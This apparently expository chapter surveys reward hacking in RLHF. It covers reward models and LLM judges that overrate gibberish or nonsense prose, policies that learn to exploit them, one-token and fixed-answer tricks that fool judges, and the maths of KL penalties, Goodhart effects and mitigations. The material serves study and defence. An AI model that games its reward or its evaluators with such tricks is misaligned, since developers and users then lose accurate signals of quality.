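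Zhang and colleagues leave defences against their attack to future work, but suggest adding the gibberish it finds to the reward model's training comparisons. Their two mappings found different strings for the same reward model, so a reward model trained to reject one set might still rate the other highly.

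## Language-model judges and GPT-5's literary prose, 2025–2026

A dedicated reward model has to learn what to penalize from comparisons, while developers can instruct a language-model judge to check whether a text makes sense. Even so, these judges often miss paragraphs that mean nothing. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at LMU Munich, suspects that this failure shaped the fiction written by OpenAI's GPT-5.

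### Polished images that make no sense

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) lists writing among the areas where the model had state-of-the-art performance. Fortune (2025) reported that the company promised "literary depth and rhythm". OpenAI also published wedding toasts and poems by GPT-5 next to ones by the older GPT-4o.

Later that month, Heilig, a theologian who works on storytelling, reported that GPT-5's fiction contained polished images that made no sense. LMU's *The discourse around AI has quasi-religious overtones* (2025) introduces him as the leader of a research group on focalization (the point of view from which a story is told) in early Christian texts.

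Heilig proposed that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 for the approval of other language models rather than human readers. His experiments test whether language models rate prose like GPT-5's highly, but they can't show whether OpenAI trained GPT-5 on such ratings. The evidence that it did is circumstantial.

### A man, a street and a surveillance camera

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP story, describes a later round of experiments. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and noticing a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions using words from several categories, including references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He had models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 rate the versions out of 10 for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times.

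One of the most extreme versions begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". *Götterdämmerung* is a Wagner opera, and a cryptographic hash is a short code computed from data, so nothing can bleed through it. The sentence continues with "eschaton pooling in existential void", and the next phrase is "Photons whispering prayers". "Eschaton" is a theological term for the end of the world.

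The grammar is close to normal, apart from some missing articles. The first sentence has a subject and a verb, followed by a descriptive phrase of a kind common in literary fiction, which makes it quite different from GPT-2's "sound flowed instantly easily" in 2019. The text is still incoherent, because a reader can't work out what happened, and the man and the street have disappeared.

The models consistently gave the nonsense higher ratings, even with reasoning turned on. AFP's story doesn't give average scores or the number of trials, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

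The result for reasoning mode is more surprising. A model that writes out its thoughts before giving a score can consider whether the hash makes sense in the sentence, but apparently this didn't help enough.

One could defend the ratings, since the plain version has very little literary quality and a reader who took the other version for experimental poetry might also prefer it. The results of Heilig's second test are harder to defend. When he added nonsense to an argument, the models sometimes rated the argument higher and sometimes lower. Lowering the rating slightly for bad writing might be reasonable, but raising it can't be, because nonsense gives no support to a conclusion.

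Errors in both directions are a particular problem if the judge's score is used as a reward. Suppose five nonsensical sentences change an argument's score by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 points. The average change is zero, so a developer who checked only the average would find no bias. But a policy trained on the scores would learn to add the sentence worth 2 points and avoid the other four.

Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and took this as a sign that somebody at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. Since he had published the phrases, later models may instead have been trained on text about the experiment. Either way, a judge that recognises these phrases may still fail to recognise nonsense it hasn't seen before.

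### Whether vocabulary or structure earns the points

*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) studied how two reasoning models rate literature, and its results seem at first to conflict with Heilig's. The main model, DeepSeek R1, first sorted 30 texts into six levels, from work by Nobel laureates to anonymous forum posts, and placed 24 correctly.

Moëll then took passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, and weakened one feature at a time. For example, Morrison's "124 was spiteful" became "124 was mean". DeepSeek R1 rated every version in five separate runs, and Alibaba's QwQ did so once. These are the average losses on a 10-point scale:

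| Change to the passage | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm flattened | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice made generic | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Sentence structure simplified | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

For DeepSeek R1, simplifying the structure lowered the score almost seven times as much as simplifying the vocabulary. The effect also varied by author. Simplifying Fitzgerald's sentences lowered his score by 6.2 points, and rewriting Woolf in a neutral voice lowered hers by 5.7, but rewriting Orwell in a neutral voice lowered his by only 0.4. If word choice matters so little, adding words like "eschaton" shouldn't raise scores much either.

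But Heilig's edits changed the sentence structure as well as the vocabulary. His starting text consists of three short, simple sentences, much like the fragments that Moëll's structural edits produced. The extreme version has a longer sentence with a trailing descriptive phrase. This structure may account for some of its higher rating, which would make the two results largely consistent.

Moëll's passages may also have kept high scores because they are famous. In the sorting task, DeepSeek R1 named the author or the work for four of the five literary texts. Those four averaged 9.5, while the one it didn't name, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8. A judge that recognises Morrison may give a high score even after "spiteful" is changed to "mean". Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because making all the changes together still lowered the score by more than five points.

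To test this further, Moëll wrote imitations of five famous authors with new characters and settings. The imitations averaged 7.8, compared with 9.3 for the originals. The originals are better, which presumably explains part of the gap, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of fame.

None of Moëll's edits made a passage meaningless, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a judge lowers its score when a text stops making sense. The "worse" versions are plainer, and some are probably easier to understand. The experiment also had no human ratings for comparison and didn't test any of OpenAI's models.

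A possible reason why nonsense might score well is that a strange image can look deliberate even if it has no meaning. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek R1 tended to give more weight to signs of deliberate craft than to correctness, and it rated competent news writing only about 6 out of 10.

The judges' written reasoning didn't always show what affected their scores, though. It often listed precise vocabulary as a strength, but simplifying the vocabulary hardly changed the ratings. A developer who reads a judge's explanations may therefore be wrong about what a policy will learn from the scores.

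### Jokes written for GPT-4.1

A judge's odd taste matters for training only if a policy can learn to exploit it. A 2025 LessWrong post, *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, shows this on a small scale. Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, wrote jokes and was trained with GRPO on GPT-4.1's ratings of them.

The experimenters first prompted GPT-4.1 to rate how funny each joke was from 1 to 5. Qwen kept repeating classic jokes, so they switched to a more detailed rubric that also scored originality. Qwen soon wrote absurd jokes instead. It also learned to add a "bonus joke" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rated highly. One with a tiny alien spaceship got 6 out of 10 for humor and 7 for originality.

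GRPO rescales each group's scores, as in the search for gibberish, so it can turn a small preference of this kind into a strong habit. If seven of eight jokes score 6 and the one with a spaceship scores 7, training reinforces the spaceship joke as strongly as if it had scored 10.

The experimenters then asked GPT-4.1 to rate only humor, taking originality into account. Several of the top jokes now involved people being scammed by the devil, so the experimenters returned to an earlier checkpoint and trained again. According to a comment under the post, the final joke starts with a cat and a laser pointer. The cat speaks and is fired, and the story moves on to wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks", mice forming a union and a LinkedIn message sent by accident.

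Each part of this joke makes sense, unlike the gibberish strings that fool dedicated reward models, but the parts don't belong together. The joke resembles the "ensure quality and quality" loop, where short stretches are also acceptable but the whole isn't, although here the policy adds one surprise after another instead of repeating itself.

Changing the judge's prompt helped in one case. A commenter asked Claude 3.7 to rate the joke and got 6 out of 10. After the commenter told Claude that it would see both good and bad jokes and should be completely honest, Claude lowered the score to 3 and accurately explained the joke's faults. But when someone else tried to repeat this, Claude called the joke disjointed and still gave it a 7.

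A later post, *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, describes a rough reproduction using OpenAI's training service. Each prompt gave a topic, such as the moral status of AI, and the reward multiplied a score for relevance by a score for humor. A joke with no relevance to its topic would earn nothing however funny the judge found it, which removes the incentive to tell the same joke every time. The resulting jokes looked quite different from the cat's adventures, so training on a judge does not inevitably produce the absurd style.

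The original experimenters also trained for the least funny joke. When they started from Microsoft's phi-4-reasoning, the resulting joke asked why a coffee bean failed at prom and answered with dozens of repetitions of a meaningless syllable. OpenAI's o4-mini rated it 10 out of 10 for unfunniness. This is gibberish from a policy trained with a judge as its reward, but the judge scored it correctly. The problem was that the task didn't require meaningful language.

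### More than one judge

One commenter suggested averaging the ratings of three different models, so that a joke would have to exploit all of them. This works only if the models have different weaknesses. Another commenter wrote instructions for a stricter judge and used them to get a joke from o4-mini. The joke describes somebody who analyzes wheat proteins and yeast lineages, then realizes they are looking for their family history in a sourdough starter. The commenter couldn't see what it meant, but GPT-4o and Claude rated it funnier than the most popular joke on a Reddit forum. Google's Gemini rated it only slightly lower.

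This is one joke, chosen because it was bad, but there is also some evidence from poetry. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) had six language models write poems in the style of the Tang dynasty and rate one another's work. Baichuan, GLM and Mistral tended to rate their own poems above the others', while DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen tended to rate their own lower. The judges agreed most about whether a poem followed the formal rules of sound and meter. Their ratings of imagery and the authenticity of the classical language were more subjective.

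The paper suggests that the judges reinforce shared biases instead of judging independently. The scores only weakly support this, because judges would also agree if some models wrote better poems. But if the biases are shared, averaging the judges' scores would not remove them. In Google's 2023 experiments, ensembles of reward models similarly kept rewarding lists and copied text.

### Answers with almost nothing in them

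Judges can also make mistakes unrelated to taste. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted one fixed answer to every question on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with one from a strong competitor. The fixed answer ignored the questions and imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, which confused the judge about what it was comparing. It won 86.5% of the time after the benchmark's correction for length, though the judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so this is weak evidence about current models. BLEURT made a similar mistake when it gave one hotel review high scores against unrelated references.

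Judges can be fooled even when they are given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that decide whether a model's solution is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. Some judges accepted a single colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:" with no solution after it. A policy trained with such a judge can learn to write only the opening, which is much easier than solving the problem.

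These near-empty answers differ from Heilig's nonsense, which is full of unusual words. The judge may mark them correct because correct solutions often begin the same way, so such openings appear mostly with good work in its training data. The researchers reduced the problem by training a judge on truncated solutions labeled as wrong. Bukharin and colleagues similarly repaired dedicated reward models by adding the missing bad examples.

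### What OpenAI has disclosed

Heilig's explanation of GPT-5's prose is plausible because language models reward the kind of nonsense he describes, and a policy can learn to produce what a judge rewards. But no one has yet shown that OpenAI trained GPT-5's writing on the ratings of such a judge.

The most direct evidence is a news report in The Decoder that OpenAI was relying more and more on reinforcement learning, and especially on a "universal verifier" that automatically rates responses, even for subjective tasks like creative writing. If the report is right, a model of some kind probably graded fiction during training. But the report doesn't show that this grader overrated meaningless imagery, and the grader may have differed a great deal from the chat models that Heilig tested.

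OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 says the company used reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to think before they answer. It also lists material from human trainers among the training data. Neither detail shows who or what judged GPT-5's fiction.

A GPT model might also rate GPT-like prose highly for the simpler reason that the writing and judging models come from the same company and probably learned from much of the same text. They could share a preference for certain images even if nobody had used one to train the other. Heilig found that the preference persisted from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which fits this explanation about as well as his own, that models used to judge each other's work pass such effects on to later versions.

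OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains in detail why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. A reward had spread the habit through these models. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

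The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. Its staff compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions. This could be because the same network writes both kinds of response. Raising a rare word's logit by c multiplies its probability by about e^c, whatever the probability was before. If c is 1.1, a word with a probability of 0.3% under the Nerdy instructions rises to 0.9%, and one with a probability of 0.01% elsewhere rises to 0.03%. This assumes that training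 raises the logit equally in both settings, which OpenAI doesn't claim to have tested.

The habit then had a way into later models. OpenAI reused some of the policy's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. Those examples contained goblins, so the next model became more likely to write about them, and its own outputs could supply the next set of examples. When the researchers searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, they found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

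OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress such mentions.

OpenAI's account of the goblin metaphors confirms that the company rewarded style directly in this generation of models, that a reward with a narrow purpose changed the models' writing in general, and that the change outlasted the reward. OpenAI measured the habit in November 2025, but it didn't look alarming then, and the company traced it to the reward only months later. A habit of using striking but empty images could have spread in the same way. The case doesn't show that OpenAI's rewards favored nonsense, because metaphors with goblins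 in them are readable and often harmless. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the grader was a dedicated reward model or a prompted language model.

### Readers who enjoy it too

Henry Shevlin, of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, agrees that nonsense can mislead a model's judgment. But he told AFP it was "not clear to me that it's so very different for human beings", since almost every form of intelligence has blind spots. He was more concerned about processes with little human oversight, such as academic journals' use of language models to review submissions. An author could exploit the same weakness in every paper the model reviews.

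A literary prize gave his comparison some support in 2026. "The Serpent in the Grove" won a regional award in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, ahead of 7,806 other entries, and appeared on the magazine Granta's website. The New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026) describes becoming certain within a few sentences that GPT had written the story. A post on X about this suspicion set off an international scandal.

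Neither recognising a style nor asking a language model can prove who wrote a story. Granta asked Claude about a story and got the answer that it "almost certainly" involved AI. The magazine kept the story online while the Commonwealth Foundation investigated.

The judges' decision matters more here than who wrote the story. The commentary *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* describes the story as full of literally nonsensical metaphors and questions how it could win an award for "lyrical precision". It adds that people write incoherent metaphors too. If that description is fair, a panel of experienced human readers rewarded much the same thing as Heilig's language models did.

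Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, note that people in controlled studies often rate works by language models above works by humans, even though the models' work can seem generic and hollow. They argue that the models produce kitsch, which is art with easy appeal but little substance, because of how developers train them. In their own experiment, readers found stories by language models kitschier than human ones, after the analysis accounted for what each reader meant by "kitsch".

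Kitsch usually makes sense, so it is a milder fault than nonsense like a haemorrhaging corpus. But it suggests another way GPT-5 could have come to write as it does. If human raters read quickly and favor whatever sounds literary, a reward model can learn that preference quite accurately, as it may have learned to prefer flattery. The policy could then fill its stories with empty images even without a language-model judge.

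Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by training two copies of the same model to write fiction, one on human ratings and the other on a language model's, and then asking careful readers to count the images that make no sense. If both copies produced such images equally often, Heilig would still be right about the judges' taste, but he would no longer have his main reason for blaming it for GPT-5's prose.

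## What a penalty for leaving ordinary language can and cannot prevent

The KL penalty kept GPT-2's cheerful fiction grammatical in 2019, but two of Hugging Face's summarisers learned to leave out the spaces between words even though they were trained with the penalty. Part of the difference can be explained by the exact formula for the policy that maximises the penalised reward.

### The policy that training aims at

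For a given prompt x, training tries to maximise

J(π) = the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) over responses y drawn from π

Now take the optimal policy that Ziegler and colleagues gave in 2019 and call it π*:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/ρ) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the first formula cancels ρ and leaves

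J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best policy is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof in a more general form.

The formula becomes more useful when it compares two responses, a and b, because Z drops out:

log( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = log( ρ(a) / ρ(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

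Suppose a nonsense string is 60 nats less likely than a fluent sentence under the reference model but scores 4 points more. The string's advantage from the reward is 4/β nats, and it needs more than 60:

| β | Advantage from the reward | After subtracting 60 | What the best policy writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 nats | −20 | The sentence, 485 million times as often |
| 0.07 | 57 nats | −3 | The sentence, about 17 times as often |
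| 0.06 | 67 nats | +7 | The string, about 790 times as often |
| 0.05 | 80 nats | +20 | The string, 485 million times as often |

The two are equal at β = 4/60, or about 0.067. Lowering β from 0.07 to 0.06 would therefore move the best policy from mostly prose to almost entirely nonsense, and the developer would have little warning.

The table compares one string with one sentence, but nonsense comes in many variants. At β = 0.08 the string ends up 10 nats behind, so the best policy writes it once for every 22,000 times it writes the sentence. If 100,000 variants scored equally well and were equally probable under the reference model, the policy would write one of them more often than that sentence. (Fluent text has variants too, so the total depends on both counts.)

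*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as updating beliefs on evidence. The reference model supplies the prior probabilities, and e^(r/β) is the strength of the evidence from the reward. This interpretation explains why the penalty preserves fluency and variety. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want.

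On the same reading, a small β makes training rely heavily on the reward model. A lead of 4 points means the reward model predicts odds of about 55 to 1 that a labeler would choose the higher-scoring text. With β = 1, training would multiply the reference model's odds of producing that text rather than the other by the same factor. With β = 0.05, it multiplies them by 55 to the 20th power, even though the reward model may agree with labelers only 70% of the time.

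A real run may stop long before it reaches π*. In the gold-model experiments of 2022, the penalty worked much like stopping early. The penalty also makes the nonsense harder for the policy to find. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score usually arrives at the end of a response, while the penalty is spread across the tokens. The policy therefore incurs a penalty for each improbable token as it writes it, but receives the score for the whole string only at the end.

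### Errors with heavy tails

In the worked example, the reward model overrates nonsense by a fixed amount. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when errors vary and a few are enormous. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the reward model's error.

Let F(t) be the probability that the error on one of the reference model's own responses exceeds t. The error is heavy-tailed if e^(at) × F(t) grows without limit for every positive a, which means that F(t) falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. An error with F(t) = 1/t³ is heavy-tailed. An error that follows a bell curve is light-tailed, and so is one with F(t) = e^−t.

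Their first theorem is that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an average error as large as you like at a KL divergence as small as you like. The proof constructs one. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, leaving everything else in proportion. The average goes up by at least about c, because the policy now gets an error of t or more in a fraction c/t of its responses. With c = 10, the costs for the two example tails are:

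| Threshold t | Share of responses above it | KL divergence if F(t) = 1/t³ | KL divergence if F(t) = e^−t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain in reward falls to almost zero as the threshold rises. With the exponential tail, it never falls much below 10 nats.

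A second theorem shows that if true quality V is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference model has almost the same average quality. In the last row of the table, the policy writes one wildly overrated response in 100,000 and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its reward rises by 10 points or more with no benefit to readers. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

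The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In that last row, the reference model would produce the overrated response once in 10^18 attempts, so a run that samples two million responses would almost certainly never include it. Kwa and colleagues also expect that in practice the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together. They are more worried about a controller that holds the divergence at a target, as OpenAI's did in 2019. They argue that once the reward is very large, the best way for a policy to exploit the reward model more severely while staying at that target is to let its other responses get worse.

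The result is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, meaning that knowing a response's quality doesn't help predict its error. If quality also has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality keeps rising, without limit, as the penalty weight β approaches zero.

### Measuring the tails of real reward models

The team then tested two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling, by scoring 30,000 strings of random tokens with each. They also had Starling score 16,000 responses by Llama 2's chat model, which are closer to what a policy would write at the start of training. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but one of the two statistical tests was consistent with a light tail.

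Sampling rarely produces extreme rewards, so the team also searched for high-scoring strings by swapping tokens. The best string scored about 2.2 on Starling, and Llama's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Picking the best of many ordinary drafts could raise the average reward far more at the same KL divergence.

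This is reassuring about those two reward models, but the search was modest, and the researchers say a stronger method might find more. Two years later, reinforcement learning found gibberish that Skywork's reward model scored above GPT-5's answers, although random tokens scored far below those answers. The gibberish is also extremely improbable under any ordinary language model, so its high score doesn't imply that Skywork's errors are heavy-tailed. But the result does show that tens of thousands of random samples can miss very high scores that optimization can find.

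### Why independence is the weak assumption

If reward models have light tails, the favorable theorem seems to promise that overoptimisation won't happen. But it does happen, in the 2020 summaries and in the gold-model experiments. *Catastrophic Goodhart* acknowledges the conflict and suggests that the independence assumption is to blame. (It also leaves open that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones didn't.)

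A reward model's errors are unlikely to be independent of the text's quality when the text is nonsense. Reward models make their largest errors on text unlike that in their training comparisons, and most of that text is bad. In the toy model, the most overrated text is a string of pleasant words, which is also one of the worst texts.

It is also not enough for the reward model to be right on average. The paper gives a counterexample in which true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the mean get a random error with a variance of 4, and all others get no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and its tail is light. About one response in a billion is good enough to score above 6 without any error, while about one in a thousand is mediocre but scores above 6 because of a large positive error.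 Nearly all responses that score above 6 are therefore mediocre, and raising the threshold further can't lift their average quality much above 1.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. They mention a bounded reward as one remedy. If scores always lie between 0 and 1, then at β = 0.05 no string can gain more than 1/0.05 = 20 nats from its score, and the nonsense in the first example would need 60. A bounded reward is less suitable where extreme outcomes matter, as in the paper's example of an automated stock trader. If its reward were clipped, the trader would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

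GRPO weakens this protection because it divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty. If that standard deviation is 0.1, this has the same effect as cutting the penalty's weight, β, to a tenth.

### What an imitation of people permits

So far we have treated the reference model as a good standard of ordinary text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that this model only imitates the people who wrote its training data, and that keeping a policy close to the model doesn't ensure that the policy writes like those people.

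Suppose a person would never write a certain phrase, but a model trained on that person's writing gives it a probability of 1%, because no finite sample can rule it out. The model is still a good imitation, with a divergence from person to model of 0.01 nats. A policy that matches the model, and so also writes the phrase 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

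The paper's main theorem is about an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program imitates the humans in the data until an unprecedented event occurs, and maximises reward afterwards. The data provide no evidence against this program because they don't include the event. If the extra instructions take 20 bits (an invented figure), the predictor gives the program about a millionth of the weight of the plain human imitation. A policy can therefore switch to maximising reward after the event for a single penalty of about 14 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and the paper proves that this happens extremely slowly.

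No language model is such a predictor, so the team looked for the same pattern in a real one. The reference model was Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text. In each 256-token conversation between a teacher and a student, the policy wrote the teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive the student's replies were. The team capped the policy's total KL divergence from Mixtral in each conversation instead of penalizing it.

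When the penalty allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the policy learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, and empty messages on both sides left room for many replies. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral also predicted more empty messages, so each further one added almost no divergence. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently.

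A budget of 10 nats allows behavior that the reference model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real transcripts has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated Mixtral's own teacher better than the 10-nat policy's teacher 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat policy's teacher 89% of the time.

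Silence isn't gibberish, but like the repeated notes in the GPT-2 music experiment and the "ensure quality and quality" loop, it adds little divergence once it has started. A low divergence per token is therefore poor reassurance. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the divergence per token fell, but the share of silent turns stayed about the same or rose. A limit of 20 nats isn't loose, since OpenAI's final summarisers were 14 and 18 nats from their starting point.

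The proposed alternative is a more cautious reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation of the data gives it. If three explanations put a phrase at 1%, 0.1% and 0%, the cautious model puts it at 0%, and no policy with a finite divergence from that model can write it. These minimum probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but nobody knows how to compute such a model at a useful scale, so there are no experiments.

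### Retraining on the policy's new outputs

Another approach is to let the policy drift and keep correcting the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four full rounds of this. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled them, and a new 70-million-parameter reward model learned from the labels. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps with almost no penalty. The penalty coefficient β was 0.0001, so even a KL divergence of 200 nats would lower the reward by only 0.02 points.

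In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at high divergences. Two choices mattered most:

- Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked better than using only the newest ones or a sample, especially between 50 and 200 nats.
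- Restarting the policy from the original model each time worked better than continuing from the last one. Policies that continued often couldn't recover from early overoptimisation, and their average gold score never got above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained whatever the team tried. The usual limits of a gold model apply, and the policy had only 410 million parameters.

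New comparisons cost money, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old ones. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy has become more likely to write:

weight = ( π(A) / π₁(A) ) × ( π(B) / π₁(B) )

A and B are the two responses in the pair, π is the current policy, and π₁ is the model that wrote both responses. If π writes A four times as often as π₁ did and B half as often, the pair counts double.

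A gold model rated summaries from the ordinary 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Three rounds of the new method raised this to 73.6%. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

It's less clear that the weights cause the improvement. The raw weights vary so much that the team raised them to the power of 0.001, which makes a pair with a raw weight of e^40 count only 4% more than one with a raw weight of 1. The method also makes each round's starting policy the new reference model for the KL penalty. In a test with a single run of each version, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came from changing the reference model.

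Reweighting also can't supply information that the comparisons lack. If they include only fluent sentences, no choice of weights can determine how much the toy model deducts for bad grammar. Wolf's method does better because once a policy starts writing nonsense, the next round of comparisons includes some of that nonsense.

### Rewards that assume the worst

Pessimistic reward models instead lower any score that the human comparisons don't support. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train one by fine-tuning an ordinary reward model. At each step, the starting language model writes a set of drafts, typically 64, and the reward model scores them. The update lowers the score of the highest-scoring draft relative to an ordinary response, while a second term keeps the reward model's predictions in line with the human comparisons.

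In the toy model, the comparisons don't determine how much the reward model should deduct for errors. Scoring text pessimistically where there is no evidence would settle this in favor of a larger deduction. That would lower the score of ungrammatical text that the reward model had rated highly, without worsening its predictions about any two fluent sentences.

The team trained summarisers with PPO on the ordinary and the pessimistic reward, with and without a KL penalty. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the results with human-written summaries:

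| Reward | With penalty: win rate | KL in nats | Without penalty: win rate | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward failed badly. The other policy did not, even though it ended 114 nats from its starting point, further than the Hugging Face policies that stopped using spaces. So a large divergence leads the policy to write text that an ordinary reward model scores unreliably, but it doesn't itself make the text bad.

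There is stronger evidence that the penalty can be dropped than that it should be. The best pessimistic policy beat the policy trained on the ordinary reward with a penalty by only 0.6 percentage points, and both used models with a billion parameters. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, Xu and colleagues report a larger lead, 98.3 against 91.8. But that score measures only how positive a review is, and GPT-2's gibberish in 2019 was also good at being positive.

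The fine-tuning also corrects only the high ratings given to sampled drafts, and 64 drafts from an ordinary language model will hardly ever include word salad. It can correct a preference for padding, because some drafts are always longer than others. A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that the method removed most of the reward model's bias towards long responses.

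### When nothing scores the prose

Strange text can also appear when the reward is accurate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to reason about mathematics, code and logic. One reward came from a program that checked the final answer, and another encouraged the model to put its reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these tasks because it had found that policies exploit such models in long training runs.

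The training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. DeepSeek attributes the language mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, mostly English and Chinese.

The departures from plain English in R1-Zero's reasoning have a different cause from the nonsense in earlier cases, though they look like a milder form of it. OpenAI's summariser wrote "thoght wise" because its reward model scored such text highly, and a plain English version would have scored lower. R1-Zero wasn't gaming a reward model, because none scored its prose. Rewriting its reasoning in plain English and keeping the answer would leave the reward exactly the same.

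Under the formula for the best policy, when two solutions earn the same reward, the readable one is favored only because it is more probable under the reference model. R1-Zero had a KL penalty, but it was weak. With β at 0.001, a solution that scored one point higher could be 1,000 nats less probable under the reference model and still be equally probable under the best policy. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times in the run. After each replacement, the penalty no longer counted the drift that had already happened.

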